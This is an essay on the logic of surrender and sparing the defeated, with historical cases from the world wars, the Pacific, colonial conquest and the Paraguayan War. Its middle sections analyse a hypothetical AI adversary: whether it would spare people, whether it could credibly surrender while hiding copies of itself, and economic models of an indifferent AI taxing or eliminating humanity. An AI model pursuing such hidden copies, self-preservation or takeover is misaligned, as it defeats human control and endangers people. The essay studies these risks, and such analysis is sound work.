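Suppose a cornered soldier has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if he fights on. If the enemy spares 90 per cent of those who give up, and 95 per cent of prisoners survive captivity, surrender raises his chance to about 86 per cent. If the enemy spares only half, and 70 per cent of prisoners survive, surrender lowers his chance to 35 per cent, so he does better to keep fighting. In *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012), the political scientist Ryan Grauer builds a theory on this wish to survive, arguing that wars end when soldiers on the losing side find surrender more attractive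 than resistance, not when one side wipes out the other.

Soldiers who are offered a surrender must also decide whether to accept it, a choice Ferguson called the "captor's dilemma" in a 2004 article on prisoner killing. *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) sets out his reasoning. Prisoners can provide information and labour, serve as hostages, and encourage their comrades to give up too. But someone who seems to be surrendering may be bluffing, and escorting prisoners to the rear takes men away from the front.

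Accepting a surrender mostly benefits the captor's army, but the captor takes most of the risk. Suppose one surrender in 200 is a trick that kills the captor, and that shooting a prisoner makes other enemies fight on and kill one more man from the captor's division of 10,000. By shooting, the captor avoids a 1 in 200 risk of death and adds only about 1 in 10,000. His division loses one life to save an average of 1/200 of a life. An army that wants its enemies to surrender therefore has to stop its soldiers from shooting prisoners, even though shooting is safer for each soldier.

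### Where the trust comes from

The law supplies some of the trust. The Hague Convention of 1907 forbade armies to kill enemies who had surrendered or to announce that they would give no quarter. The British army's legal manual of 1914 added that a commander may not kill prisoners because they slow him down or eat his supplies. But the army hardly ever prosecuted soldiers who broke these rules at the front, and some officers encouraged soldiers to break them by pointing out that every prisoner would take a day's rations from them.

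One false surrender could make soldiers much less willing to trust the next. At Cagnicourt in September 1918, two German machine-gunners stood up with their hands raised. A Canadian lieutenant rose to accept their surrender, and someone shot him dead. His men killed the crews of two machine guns, then many other Germans who were coming out of the village to surrender.

Reciprocity protects prisoners after they leave the front, because each side usually holds some of the other's men. But retaliation can make their treatment worse. In October 1942 Germany handcuffed more than a thousand British and Canadian prisoners after British raiders tied the hands of Germans they captured. Britain and Canada handcuffed German prisoners in return, and Germany then handcuffed about three times as many. That month Hitler ordered his forces to kill captured commandos, citing the tying of prisoners as one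 reason. Britain and Canada ended their reprisal in December. Reciprocity also protects prisoners only if each government cares what happens to its captured soldiers.

An attacker's reputation for keeping surrender terms matters most before the surrender, while defenders are deciding whether to yield. In early modern Europe, a garrison that surrendered a besieged town early could often march out with its weapons and flags, while one that held out until the attackers stormed the walls risked massacre. The custom gave defenders a reason to surrender early, but only if the attackers were known to honor it.

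### Whether killing prisoners lengthened the world wars

Germany and its allies were defeated in both world wars, although they killed 35 per cent more soldiers than they lost in the First and 144 per cent more in the Second. In *You don't win wars just by killing people*, Ferguson concludes that victory goes to the side that persuades the other to surrender. He thinks German and Japanese soldiers fought on after 1944 because surrender had become too dangerous on the Eastern Front and in the Pacific.

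Death rates in captivity varied widely. By Ferguson's count, one British prisoner in 29 died in German custody. Legion Magazine reports his figures for the Eastern Front, where 35.8 per cent of German prisoners died in Soviet custody and 57.5 per cent of Soviet prisoners died in German custody. The earlier comparison of the Ruhr with the Eastern Front suggests that German soldiers knew roughly what to expect from each enemy.

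Dollery and Parsons think the argument holds in full only for the Eastern Front. German troops surrendered in very large numbers in Tunisia, and the French army did so in 1940, so difficulty in surrendering can't explain the whole war. In the Pacific, the Americans had little success persuading Japanese soldiers to surrender until their Emperor told them the war was over.

The First World War also complicates Ferguson's argument. He uses it as an example of a war that ended fairly quickly because soldiers felt able to surrender, but Canadian troops killed prisoners more often in its last hundred days, just as Germans were surrendering in huge numbers. Still, the British took around half a million German prisoners during the war, so most men who gave up could expect to live. Soldiers seem to surrender even to an enemy that sometimes kills prisoners, as long as they are clearly more likely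 to survive than if they fight on.

Mass surrender doesn't always end a war. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, but the Soviet Union kept fighting. Killing prisoners probably prolonged the war in the east, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, because Hitler would have refused to settle anyway.

### How surrender spreads

A soldier who keeps fighting while his comrades give up takes a large risk for nothing, so he has reason to look for signs of what they will do, such as a recent surrender elsewhere. In *Until the Bitter End?*, Lehmann and Zhukov (2017) examined 597 battles from 82 conflicts between 1939 and 2011 to see whether one surrender makes others more likely.

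They found that more soldiers surrendered in a battle when more of their own army had surrendered in earlier ones. An increase of one standard deviation in past surrenders went with an increase of 0.27 standard deviations in the next battle, measured on a logarithmic scale. Surrenders by other armies fighting the same enemy had a slightly smaller effect, 0.24. For an average summer battle fought by the Soviet army in the Second World War, raising the number of recent Soviet prisoners from zero to 300,000, roughly the number taken at Smolensk in 1941, raised the predicted number who surrendered from about 69,000 to 297,000.

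Soldiers were also more likely to surrender if generals had recently done so. A country's power, its type of government and its use of conscripts explained almost nothing once the model included what had happened in earlier battles.

Earlier surrenders clearly made further surrender more likely when the captor had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners. Earlier surrenders had no discernible effect in the roughly 30 per cent of cases where the captor had not ratified them. Ratification alone did not make surrender more common, so a promise of good treatment may work mainly by letting surrender spread once it has started. But countries that ratify such treaties differ in many other ways from those that don't, and soldiers may be responding to those differences.

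It is also hard to tell whether soldiers surrender because others have or because their army is collapsing. About 10,000 German soldiers a day surrendered on the Western Front in March 1945, rising to 39,000 a day in the first half of April and 59,000 a day in the second half. They may have been copying one another, but they were also running out of fuel, ammunition and places to retreat to. Lehmann and Zhukov found that heavy past losses did not predict surrender. This is some evidence for imitation, although a surrounded army can be in a hopeless position without having lost many men. The published article, *Until the Bitter End?* (2018), keeps their main finding.

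### The Pacific War

About 21,000 Japanese troops defended Iwo Jima in February 1945. The Americans took 216 prisoners, about 1 per cent of the garrison, in five weeks of battle, and another 867 while clearing the island afterwards. On Okinawa a few months later they captured 11,250 men, about 12 per cent of the defenders, though nearly a third of the prisoners were unarmed labourers.

Japan's military code of 1941 told soldiers to die rather than suffer the shame of being taken prisoner. Their superiors told them that the Allies would torture or kill them. Medical officers killed wounded men who could not be moved, or gave them grenades to kill themselves. American and Australian troops were furious about Japanese treatment of prisoners, and they knew that some Japanese soldiers had pretended to surrender or had used grenades against men who tried to help them. An Australian jungle warfare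 school advised its students to shoot any Japanese soldier who came forward with closed hands.

Each side therefore confirmed what the other feared. A wartime American government report suggested that fear of being killed may have done more than fear of disgrace to keep Japanese soldiers from surrendering, and most of those who surrendered expected to die. But many of the men captured on Okinawa were new local recruits who had not received the army's usual indoctrination, so the code probably mattered too.

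Reciprocity could do little to help, because Japan's government did not want its captured soldiers back. When the Allies sent it the prisoners' names, it withheld them from their families so that it could maintain that nobody had been captured. From May 1944 the American army tried instead to change its own soldiers' behaviour by teaching them that prisoners were useful and, according to Ferguson, offering extra leave and ice cream for taking Japanese soldiers alive. The number of prisoners rose, and American soldiers who had seen Japanese soldiers surrender became more willing to accept a surrender themselves.

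The war still ended with a surrender. On 15 August 1945 the Emperor announced on the radio that Japan had accepted the Allied terms. A group of officers had seized the palace to stop the broadcast, but they failed. More than four million troops in the home islands laid down their arms without an invasion, and those overseas followed, although fighting with Soviet forces continued for some days. The high command declared that men who obeyed the order would not count as prisoners, which removed the disgrace of surrendering. Princes flew to the overseas headquarters to make sure commanders believed the order was genuine.

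A handful of Japanese soldiers did not believe that Japan had surrendered. Hiroo Onoda held out in the Philippine jungle until 1974, when his former commander flew there to order him to stop. His case supports Lynn's point about command. Millions of men who would not have surrendered on their own did so because someone with authority over them ordered it.

### The demand for unconditional surrender

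President Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He wanted to stop Germans from claiming again that their army had never lost, and to reassure Stalin that the other Allies would not make a separate peace. Lynn notes that governments have hardly ever signed such surrenders, and says the debate over the demand's use in 1945 is probably the most important one about surrender among modern military historians.

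Critics say the demand for unconditional surrender gave the losers no reason to stop. In Japan's case, they point to the Allies' failure to promise that the Emperor could stay. Henry Stimson, the American war secretary, wanted the Allies to say that Japan could keep its monarchy, but President Truman's government removed the passage from the declaration it issued at Potsdam in July 1945. Japan first offered to surrender on 10 August, on condition that the Emperor keep his position. The American reply left unclear whether he would, and the Emperor accepted it four days later. An explicit promise might have brought peace sooner.

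The evidence against this view is stronger. In July 1945 the Japanese ambassador in Moscow suggested to his foreign minister that Japan accept the Allied terms if it could keep the imperial house. The minister refused, in a message that American codebreakers read. Even on 9 August, after the first atomic bomb and the Soviet attack, half of Japan's six-man war council wanted three further conditions, including no occupation of the home islands. They hoped to win better terms by inflicting very heavy losses on an invasion force. The demand for unconditional surrender may have prolonged the war by some days in August, but it probably wasn't what kept Japan fighting in July. It made even less difference in Germany while Hitler was alive.

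"Unconditional" was also a misleading description of the terms Japan received. The Potsdam declaration promised that the Allies would not enslave the Japanese or destroy their nation, and that disarmed soldiers could go home. The United States largely kept its promise to let the soldiers go home. The Soviet Union, which had joined the declaration, held more than half a million Japanese who had been disarmed and could no longer resist, and around 60,000 of them died in its labour camps.

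### Losers who have to live with the winner

Japan's soldiers mostly went home, but the losers of a civil war have to disarm among their enemies, often under a government that those enemies control. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that this is why civil wars are so hard to settle. She found that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended when one side killed or expelled the other, or forced it to surrender. Negotiations nearly always succeeded if an outside power agreed to protect both sides while they disarmed, and usually failed if none did.

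Outside powers may prefer to guarantee settlements that already look promising, so Walter's figures probably overstate how much a guarantee helps. But Colombia's FARC guerrillas did face the danger she describes. After they helped found a legal party in 1985, paramilitaries and members of the security forces murdered thousands of its members. The FARC kept its weapons for another three decades, then gave them up under United Nations supervision after a peace agreement in 2016. More than 400 of its former fighters have been murdered since.

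The American Civil War shows that a winner can sometimes enforce its own promises to those who surrender. In April 1865 General Grant let Robert E. Lee's soldiers go home and promised that the government would leave them alone if they obeyed the law. When a grand jury indicted Lee for treason that June, Grant threatened to resign unless the government dropped the case, and it did. The government would have found it hard to punish Lee without the support of the general who had beaten him.

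### Surrendering to machines

Soldiers have been surrendering to machines for decades. In 1991 Iraqi troops on an island off Kuwait waved white cloths at a small American drone because they knew it was directing a battleship's guns. In 2022 Ukraine's army published instructions for Russians who wanted to surrender to a drone. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered by signalling to a drone's camera and following the drone across the battlefield. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a position, and the Russians in it, using only drones and ground robots. In each case, a person was watching and decided to accept the surrender.

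Even when a person is watching, people trying to surrender can be killed because the attacker has no way to take them prisoner. In 2007 an American helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised the crew that nobody could surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed the men. Other lawyers have disputed that advice. A small attack drone cannot take prisoners either, since it carries nobody who can search or guard them.

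The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether armies could ethically use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. Recognising surrender is hard because it requires judging what someone intends. A man with his hands up may be giving in or preparing a trick, and a wounded man may be unable to raise his hands. Soldiers get this wrong too, but they know what it is like to be frightened and want to live.

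A robot can wait a few seconds longer than a frightened soldier would before firing on someone who appears to be surrendering, because a false surrender would destroy only the robot. Armies could also agree on a surrender signal that machines can easily detect, such as a radio beacon. But soldiers without beacons would then be worse off, and commanders would have a strong reason to confiscate their own soldiers' beacons to stop them from surrendering.

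### Whether an AI would spare people who yield

An AI adversary could want prisoners for several of the reasons Ferguson lists. The most robust reason is that sparing some people encourages others to give up, which holds even if the AI needs nothing from people, as long as their resistance hinders it.

An AI adversary might also keep its word in battle more reliably than human armies do. It would have no dead comrades to avenge. A human soldier who accepts a surrender takes a risk for his division's benefit. If one system controlled all the AI's machines, it would bear the risk and get the benefit itself, so that conflict of interest would disappear.

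Keeping promises to those who surrender encourages others to yield, but that incentive lasts only while somebody is still resisting. Human victors have usually had other reasons to keep their promises, such as the reactions of their allies and their own public, and the prospect of later wars. People who surrendered to an AI would be in a similar position to Walter's civil-war losers, but possibly without any outside power to protect them. They could still rationally surrender if the alternative were certain death, though an AI that intended to kill them later would make the same offer as one that intended to keep its promise.

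### Whether an AI could surrender

A human prisoner has only one body, so once he is behind a fence he is no longer at the front, and his captors can count the rifles his unit hands over. An AI that surrendered one copy of itself might have others running elsewhere, and its captors would find it very hard to prove that there were no others. They might reasonably treat its offer as the Australian school treated closed hands. The captured copy would also be of little use as a hostage if the AI could easily replace it.

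An AI's surrender would be more credible if it gave up things it could not copy, such as weapons, factories, power stations and the computers it runs on. People could check that it had handed these over, and a hidden copy of the AI would be much less dangerous without them.

The AI would also need to trust people, who would have good reason to delete it or change its goals once they had disarmed it. A promise to keep a copy in storage would be worth something to an AI that wanted to survive, but very little to one that cared only about what it could achieve in the world.

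An AI adversary's surrender would also depend on whether anyone could order it. If the AI's copies shared the same goals and recognised each other's messages as genuine, one decision might stop them all, as the Emperor's did. A group of different AIs might have no one who could order them all to stop. A single copy that refused to stop could be a much bigger problem than Onoda was, because it could make more copies.

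## Whether the victor needs the defeated population alive

People who surrender have more reason to trust a victor that wants something from them. A conqueror may spare a defeated population because it wants their work, taxes or produce. This explanation fits some of the worst cases in history, where the victor wanted only the land. It fits other cases less well, because victors have often spared people of little use to them and sometimes killed people who were very useful. An AI adversary that could do all human work itself would not have this reason to spare anyone.

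### The bandit who settles down

The best-known version of the argument is in the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had read about Feng Yuxiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his subjects heavily but fought off a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wondered why they would prefer a thief who stayed and kept taking from them.

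His answer was that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A "stationary bandit", who controls a territory and plans to stay, loses if he takes so much that people stop producing. Suppose villagers harvest 100 sacks of grain when nobody taxes them, and one sack fewer for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who takes 90 per cent gets 9 of the 10 sacks they still grow. At 50 per cent, they grow 50 sacks and he gets 25, the most he can collect. He also has a reason to protect the villagers and repair their dykes, because half of any extra grain will be his.

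A roving bandit would take 100 sacks in the first year, but if the villagers then planted nothing, the stationary bandit would have collected more in total by the fifth year. Olson saw that this restraint depends on how long a ruler expects to last. A ruler who expects to lose power next year has little reason to leave the villagers anything.

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could usually exploit modern industrial countries, although factory workers and engineers might be harder to exploit than peasants because an occupier depends on their skill and cooperation. Germany ran occupied France with rather few of its own officials, and by 1943 it was taking more than a third of French output. Most people had to keep working to eat, and open resistance was dangerous.

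Liberman's cases show that a conqueror can profit from keeping people alive. To find out whether conquerors spare people for this reason, we need to compare populations that were useful to the victor with populations that were not.

### When oil is worth more than work

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models how conflict can lead one group to kill members of another. The country's income from oil, gas or diamonds continues after the victims die, and fewer people are left to share it. But killing them also destroys whatever their work would have produced.

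In a simplified version, a country has 60 people in the ruling group and 40 in a minority, and everyone gets an equal share of the oil income. Each member of the minority also does work worth 5 a year to the ruling group. If the oil brings in 1,000 a year, the minority receives 400 and contributes 200, so the rulers would gain by killing them. If the oil brings in 300, the minority receives 120 and still contributes 200, so the rulers would lose by killing them. The rulers would gain whenever oil income per head exceeds what each member of the minority contributes. The example leaves out losses from fighting and any moral objection to murder.

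A ruling group that can keep all the oil money gains nothing from killing the people who would otherwise share it. But if a constitution or peace agreement forces the group to share, it can keep more by killing them. Esteban and colleagues therefore predict that mass killing is most likely where resource income is large, labour is unproductive, the population is polarised and institutions constrain how the income is shared.

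Esteban and colleagues tested the model on data about countries and about ethnic groups, and report that both sets of results confirm the role of natural resources and the other main factors. The data on ethnic groups are useful because oil-producing countries differ from other countries in many ways, and groups in the same country share at least some of those characteristics. But oil might also encourage killing in other ways, such as by paying for an army or freeing the government from relying on taxes.

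Rwanda in 1994 had hardly any oil or diamonds, but farmland was scarce for its population, and some killers took over their victims' fields. The case fits the prediction if land counts as the resource, though the theory becomes harder to refute if almost anything valuable can count.

### Settlers who wanted the land

The historian Patrick Wolfe, in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), describes settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". In his account, European settlers came to stay and build a new society on the land they seized. They wanted the land more than they wanted native labour, so the people living there were in the way. By elimination he meant breaking up native societies, which settlers did by expelling people and assimilating their children as well as by killing.

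He compared two rules about race in the United States that contradicted each other but both suited the settlers. Slaveholders profited from every child born to an enslaved woman, and American law came to treat people with any known black ancestor as black. A Native American child was another potential claimant to land, and officials often counted people as Indian only if enough of their ancestors had been.

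Colonisers who needed local workers behaved differently from those who didn't, even when both described the land in the same way. *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?* (Zwiers, 2025) quotes a writer called Cohn, who thought of the Mississippi Delta as empty land until planters settled it and enslaved workers cultivated it. Johannes van den Bosch, a Dutch colonial officer, said much the same about the land around his plantation in western Java. In Mississippi, the American government had pushed out most of the Choctaw in the 1830s, and planters brought in enslaved people. Van den Bosch put the local people to work instead, and when he later governed the colony he made Javanese villages grow export crops for the Dutch state. Java suffered forced labour and several famines, but its population grew several times over during the nineteenth century.

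Wanting people's labour did not always keep them alive. Spanish colonists on Hispaniola needed the Taíno to mine gold and grow food. Most estimates put the Taíno population in the hundreds of thousands in 1492, but by 1514 fewer than 30,000 were left. Disease, overwork and hunger killed most of them, and the colonists replaced them with enslaved Africans. In Australia, where settlers mostly wanted land, smallpox and other diseases killed more Aboriginal people than the settlers did directly. Wolfe's argument therefore explains settlers' aims better than it explains how many people died.

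### The Dzungars and the oasis farmers

The Qing empire conquered two quite different peoples in Central Asia in the 1750s. One of them, the Dzungars, were mostly herders. The encyclopedia article *Dzungar genocide* estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of them died from war and disease. The Qing historian Wei Yuan thought that smallpox had killed about 40 per cent of Dzungar households and the army another 30 per cent, while 20 per cent had fled. The Qianlong emperor had ordered his generals to kill the men and share out the women and children among his forces.

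The government then settled Han, Hui, Uyghur and Sibe people on state farms in the empty territory. It wanted people to work the land, but they did not have to be Dzungars. Further south, the Qing conquered the Muslim farmers of the Tarim Basin oases in 1759, left most of them in place and taxed them.

The two peoples also had different histories with the Qing, so the comparison supports the economic explanation less strongly than it appears to. The Qing and the Dzungars had fought for decades. Some Dzungar leaders submitted in 1755 and then rebelled, after which the emperor no longer trusted their promises. When the oasis town of Ush rebelled in 1765, the Qing killed its men and enslaved its women and children, although its people had been taxpayers too. The Qing probably destroyed the Dzungars because of a commitment problem, and they had little to lose economically by doing so.

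### Soviet prisoners in German hands

Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners is a better test, because the same captors changed their minds about whether they needed the prisoners' labor. In the summer of 1941, German leaders expected to win within months and were prepared to let enormous numbers of prisoners starve. At the end of October, with the war dragging on and workers scarce, Hitler ordered that prisoners be put to work in the war economy on a large scale.

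The table uses figures from the historian Christian Streit, who studied the prisoners in *Keine Kameraden* (1978). The second row includes the survivors from the first.

| Period | Prisoners held at some point | Deaths | Share who died | Deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1941 to January 1942 | 3.35 million | 2 million | 60% | about 270,000 |
| February 1942 to May 1945 | 3.7 million | 1.3 million | 35% | about 33,000 |

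The monthly death toll fell by almost 90 per cent, but only some time after Germany began to need the workers. Deaths remained extremely high in November and December, after Hitler's order. In November the army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, said that prisoners who did not work were to starve, and by then a great many were too weak to work. In March 1942 only about 167,000 Soviet prisoners were working in Germany.

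The fall also had other causes. The winter ended, typhus epidemics passed, the weakest prisoners had already died, and Germany captured far fewer new ones. The need for labour probably saved many lives, but it did so months late, and more than a third of the prisoners held in the later period still died.

### Workers whom their captors killed anyway

In 1904 the Herero people rebelled against German rule in what is now Namibia. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed destroying them because the colony needed them to raise cattle and work for the settlers. But General Lothar von Trotha, who had taken over the war, drove the Herero into the desert and announced in October that his troops would shoot any Herero man they found in the colony. Berlin overruled him in December. The army then put the survivors to forced labour in camps, where nearly half of the prisoners died. There were perhaps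 80,000 Herero before the war and about 15,000 in 1911.

German officials in the occupied Soviet Union asked in late 1941 whether they should spare Jewish workers whom the army needed. Officials in Berlin replied that economic considerations should play no part. In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in occupied Poland, warned that removing skilled Jewish workers would damage war production, and he soon lost his post. On 3 and 4 November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in camps around Lublin. Many of them had been making uniforms and other war supplies. Himmler had decided that the prisoners were dangerous, partly because of recent uprisings at Treblinka and Sobibor.

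Being useful did keep some people alive longer. People in the Łódź ghetto worked for the German army, and about 70,000 still lived there in the summer of 1944, when no other large ghetto in Poland remained. The Germans then deported nearly all of them to Auschwitz.

Victors have also spared people they had no economic use for. The United States did not need Japanese labour or taxes in 1945, but it spent about two billion dollars on food and other aid for Japan over the next few years. American voters would probably not have tolerated mass starvation under an American general, and the government soon wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union. So usefulness has been neither necessary nor sufficient for survival, though it has often helped. An AI adversary might have no voters or allies to worry about, so whether it needed people would matter more than it does with a human victor.

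### How much an AI would pay for people's help

Mohseni works out how far that need would protect people in a bargain with an AI that does not care about them. The two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI can use its share to make whatever it wants, but it is fully productive only if people get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. The AI's independence is the fraction of its productivity it keeps if people get less than that, from 0 if it can make nothing without them to 1 if it doesn't need them.

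If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. (In Mohseni's charts the factor is three, so people need a third.) An AI with an independence of 0.7 could use all the resources to make 70 units of output alone, or 100 with people's help. If it left people a fifth of the resources in return for their help, it could still make 80 units, so both sides would gain. At an independence of 0.8, the AI could make 80 units alone, so it would gain nothing from this deal. Trade can therefore keep people as well off as before only while the AI's independence is below 0.8, assuming that a fifth of the resources is also enough to sustain their work.

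People also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni measures these losses as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity, and adds them to the value of people's help.

| AI's independence | Cost people can impose | Limit on what the AI would give up | Could people get more than a fifth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
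| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Once the AI is fully independent of people, only the threat of a loss greater than 0.2 will keep it from annihilating them. This would be deterrence rather than partnership, since the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

Greater capability has no direct effect on the limit for trade. An AI that becomes ten times as capable can make ten times as much both with people's help and without it. But greater capability does weaken threats. Damage worth 30 units would be 30 per cent of an AI's output if it could make 100 units, but only 3 per cent if it could make 1,000.

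### Who gets the benefit of being needed

A "yes" in the table means that a good deal exists, but people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which is what they would have if bargaining broke down. If that were 40 per cent of the welfare they had before AI, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them little more than that, unless it had to offer more to keep them working. This could happen even if the AI depended on them completely. Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions and found that a deal good for both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but that the two sides reached one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities.

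Being needed also protects only people whom the AI cannot easily replace. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. The Dzungars were in much the same position, because the Qing had other farmers. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply that the AI depends on. They can stay as well off as before until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for them. The rest of the population would need the AI to care about them a good deal at a much lower level of independence, partly because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

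### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni proves where the limits are but assumes that AI will reach them. The paper assumes that a more capable AI will be more independent and have more bargaining power, and that a conflict will harm people more and the AI relatively less. The first assumption may be wrong if technology keeps creating work that only people can do. To become independent, an AI would also need robots that could run the whole supply chain for chips and electricity.

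If people had no leverage left, their welfare would depend on how much the AI cared about them. Mohseni concludes that the AI would eventually have to care almost perfectly, but this also assumes that its goals are insatiable, meaning it always has a valuable use for more resources. An AI whose goals could be satisfied would need to care much less about people to leave them a fifth of the resources.

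The model's standard is people's welfare before AI, which is far above survival. If people could survive on 2 per cent of the resources and work for the AI on that, trade could cover that share until independence reached 0.98. Mohseni accepts that an AI that neither needed people nor wanted anything they had could also leave them alone. A lack of need removes a reason to spare people, but a reason to harm them has to come from something else, such as competition for land and energy or fear of what they might do.

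The decline of the American horse population gives some idea of how such competition might work. Most of the population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over horses' work. Farmers had better uses for the land that fed the horses, so the population fell without anyone setting out to exterminate it. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

### An AI that taxes people

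Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI that is far stronger than people, wants their resources and gives no weight to their welfare. He treats it as one of Olson's stationary bandits. People have no reason to produce much after it steals everything, but if it taxes them instead, they keep producing and it can take a share every year.

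In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc. Stealing everything gets it 100 tonnes this year and 10 tonnes in each later year, while taxing gets it 40 tonnes every year. It will tax if it values zinc a year from now at least two thirds as much as zinc today. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because a machine with backups has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that attempts to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could backfire.

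He also describes two other protections:

- **Rival AIs.** People could move some of their production to another AI's territory if the local one took too much, so it would have a reason to take less.
- **Payment in advance.** An AI that has only one chance to rob people cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people mine only what they need for themselves, the AI may do better to pay first and collect later.

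Thompson concludes that the worst outcome could happen only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted.

He extends this reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give people it owned food, healthcare and education if this increased their output. Human slaveholders often did not. Traders brought more than two million Africans to the British Caribbean, but only about 700,000 enslaved people were alive there when Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s. Traders brought fewer than 400,000 to what became the United States, where the enslaved population had grown to about four million by 1860. Tropical disease and the brutal work of growing sugar explain part of the difference, but Caribbean planters could also buy replacements, which gave them less reason to keep people alive. An AI would have no second human population to buy from, which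 supports Thompson's argument, though it might be able to build replacements.

### Whether people would be worth the resources they use

Thompson and Mohseni agree on much of how a powerful, indifferent AI would behave, but they disagree on whether it would continue to value people's output more than the resources people use.

In the zinc example, stealing is a bad long-term choice only because production collapses to 10 tonnes a year. Suppose the AI could run the mines with its own machines and produce 60 tonnes a year. Stealing would then bring in 100 tonnes in the first year and 60 in each later year, compared with 40 a year from taxation, so the AI would steal however patient it was. A patient AI might even be more dangerous in the long run, since it would be more willing to spend years building the machines.

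Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at mining, its computing power might be worth more on other work, so it would leave the zinc to them. This is a good reason to think human work would still be worth something, but people also need land, food and energy. If a town's zinc is worth 10 a year to the AI, and the town's land and electricity would be worth 15, the AI gains by taking over the town. Mohseni makes the same reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid human work. Smith himself makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing power, since starving people to make more AI might then be profitable.

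Thompson's other two protections also fail if people's work is worth little to the AI. Rival AIs might bid for that work, but none would pay more than it was worth. People who refused to produce until the AI paid them could not put pressure on an AI that did not want their products. Thompson does consider a self-sufficient AI and suggests that people could bribe it to harm them less, but it is hard to see what they could offer.

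Thompson's argument is convincing for an AI that still needs people, and such an AI might well settle for taxing them. It gives much less reason to expect that arrangement to last. Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and electricity behind them requires people. In 2026 people still do most of the work of mining the materials, building the factories and maintaining the power stations. That would change if robots could build and repair one another without human help.

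## The Paraguayan War, when the usual endings failed

Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay between 1864 and 1870, and lost roughly half its population. Few modern wars between states have come so close to annihilation. The war could have ended earlier in several of the usual ways, since both sides could see who was winning, Paraguay asked for talks, and the attackers struggled to advance. But it continued until Brazilian soldiers killed Paraguay's president.

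### How the war went

Paraguay could reach the sea only by rivers that ran through its neighbours' territory. *Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) explains that the country had stayed independent by playing Brazil and Argentina off against each other. This became much harder after 1860, when Bartolomé Mitre took power in Buenos Aires and improved relations with Brazil. In 1864 Brazil sent troops into Uruguay to help rebels overthrow the government, and Argentina quietly supported the effort. Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, feared that his country would be next.

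López seized a Brazilian ship and invaded the Brazilian province of Mato Grosso. He then asked Argentina to let his army cross its territory towards Uruguay, and when Mitre refused, he declared war on Argentina too. By then Brazil had put its ally in power in Uruguay. In May 1865 Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay signed the secret Treaty of the Triple Alliance. They promised to respect Paraguay's independence, but also to keep fighting until they had overthrown its government. They agreed that Brazil and Argentina could take all the land they claimed from Paraguay.

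López's offensive failed within months. His navy lost at Riachuelo in June, and one of his armies surrendered at Uruguaiana in September. The allies crossed into Paraguay in April 1866. That September López met Mitre at Yataytí Corá to propose peace, but the Brazilian commander would not take part, and the allies would not reduce their territorial demands. Ten days later the allies attacked the defences at Curupaytí and lost so many men that they did not advance again for almost a year.

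The allies took the river fortress of Humaitá in 1868 and the capital, Asunción, in January 1869. López retreated into the hills and raised another army, mostly of old men and boys. In August 1869 allied troops overwhelmed his rearguard at Acosta Ñu, where many of the defenders were children. Paraguay now marks the anniversary as Children's Day. Brazilian troops caught up with López at Cerro Corá on 1 March 1870 and killed him.

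### How many people Paraguay lost

Nobody counted the dead during the war. Historians estimate the loss by subtracting the population after the war from the population before it, and they disagree about both numbers.

In 1988 the historian Vera Blinn Reber produced the lowest estimate, a loss of about 9 to 19 per cent of the population. She took the roughly 53,000 households listed in an 1864 survey and assumed 5.5 to 6 people in each, which gave a pre-war population of 292,000 to 318,000. For the population after the war, she worked backwards from the 1899 census, which counted about 491,000 people. Assuming growth of 1.8 to 2.2 per cent a year, she estimated that there were 261,000 to 293,000 people in 1870.

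Whigham and Potthast (1999), in *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, estimated a much higher loss, 60 to 69 per cent. They started with the 1846 census, which recorded about 239,000 people, and added about 50,000 for parishes whose returns were missing. They then assumed growth of 1.75 to 2.5 per cent a year until 1864, and settled on a pre-war population of 420,000 to 450,000.

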